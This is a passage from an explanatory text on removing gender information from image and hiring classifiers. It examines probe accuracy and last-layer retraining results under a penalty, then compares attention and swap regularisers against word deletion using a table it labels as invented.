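The penalty appears to have removed "male" and similar attributes, but it could also greatly reduce a probe's accuracy on an attribute with little connection to gender, such as an open mouth under DebiAN. The attributes at the top were barely affected, but their probes had almost no accuracy to lose. With the penalty, the probe for narrow eyes scored between 85.1% and 85.3% under all six training methods in the paper, which suggests that it nearly always gave the most common answer.

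The figures for "male" need a baseline too. Majumdar and colleagues' results on the same dataset imply that about 39% of the test photographs show men, so always answering "not male" would score about 61%. After the penalty, the GroupDRO network still held a good deal of information about gender, while the DebiAN network's average score was close to that baseline.

With the penalty, probe accuracy tended to be lower for attributes more closely correlated with "male", but Deng and colleagues write that these rank correlations "do not prove selective feature removal". Accuracy also depends on how common and how difficult each attribute is. A probe's success also doesn't show that the original classifier used gender.

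In their most informative test, the researchers replaced the network's last layer with a new one trained on the original, unbalanced data. Without the penalty, the GroupDRO network's accuracy on its worst group fell from 86.3% to 40.7%. With the penalty, it fell from 88.0% to 64.1%, so the vectors had become harder to misuse. However, after 30 more epochs of ordinary training on the whole network, the two versions ended at 42.6% and 44.4%. A developer who fine-tunes a penalised model should therefore repeat the whole evaluation.

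None of these tests edits the apparent gender in a photograph, so they leave open whether the hair classifier depends on it directly.

### An invented comparison of two regularisers

Suppose a developer wants a hiring model that reads biographies without depending on gender, and tries two regularisers. One penalises attention to gendered words, and the other penalises the difference in score between swapped copies. The developer also trains the three comparison models, using ten seeds for each version. The numbers in the table are invented averages, and each nonzero swap effect has a standard deviation of about 0.004.

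| Measure | No penalty | Attention penalty | Swap penalty | Attention penalty on random words | Gendered words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on gendered words | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.12 | – |
| Mean swap effect | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.004 | 0.077 | 0 |
| Probe accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | 88% | 71% | 83% | 86% | 70% |
| Accuracy, correlation reversed | 66% | 67% | 78% | 67% | 77% |
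| Ordinary accuracy | 84% | 83% | 82% | 83% | 82% |

The attention penalty does not remove the model's dependence on gender. Swapping an applicant's gender still changes the score by 0.075 on average, which is hardly less than with no penalty and about the same as with a penalty on random words. The attention penalty does give lower probe accuracy and by far the cleaner heatmap. However, the attention weights show only that the model puts less weight on the penalised positions.

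The swap effect supports the claim that the model trained with the swap penalty depends little on gender directly. Since training optimised this measure, the developer would have to calculate it for new applicants, using names that did not appear in training. Accuracy on reversed data is more independent evidence, and its rise from 66% to 78% is hard to explain unless the model relies less on gender or its proxies. The remaining fall from 82% to 78% suggests that the model still uses some proxies, and changing them one at a time could show which.

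The probe accuracies of 83% and, with the attention penalty, 71% both refute the claim that the vectors hold no trace of gender. But the 83% doesn't count against the claim about direct dependence, and the 71% doesn't show that the penalty reduced direct dependence.

The swap penalty lowers ordinary accuracy by two points. Deleting the gendered words lowers it by the same amount, does about as well on the reversed data, and guarantees a swap effect of zero for the deleted words. Based on these numbers, the developer has no reason to prefer either regulariser to deletion.
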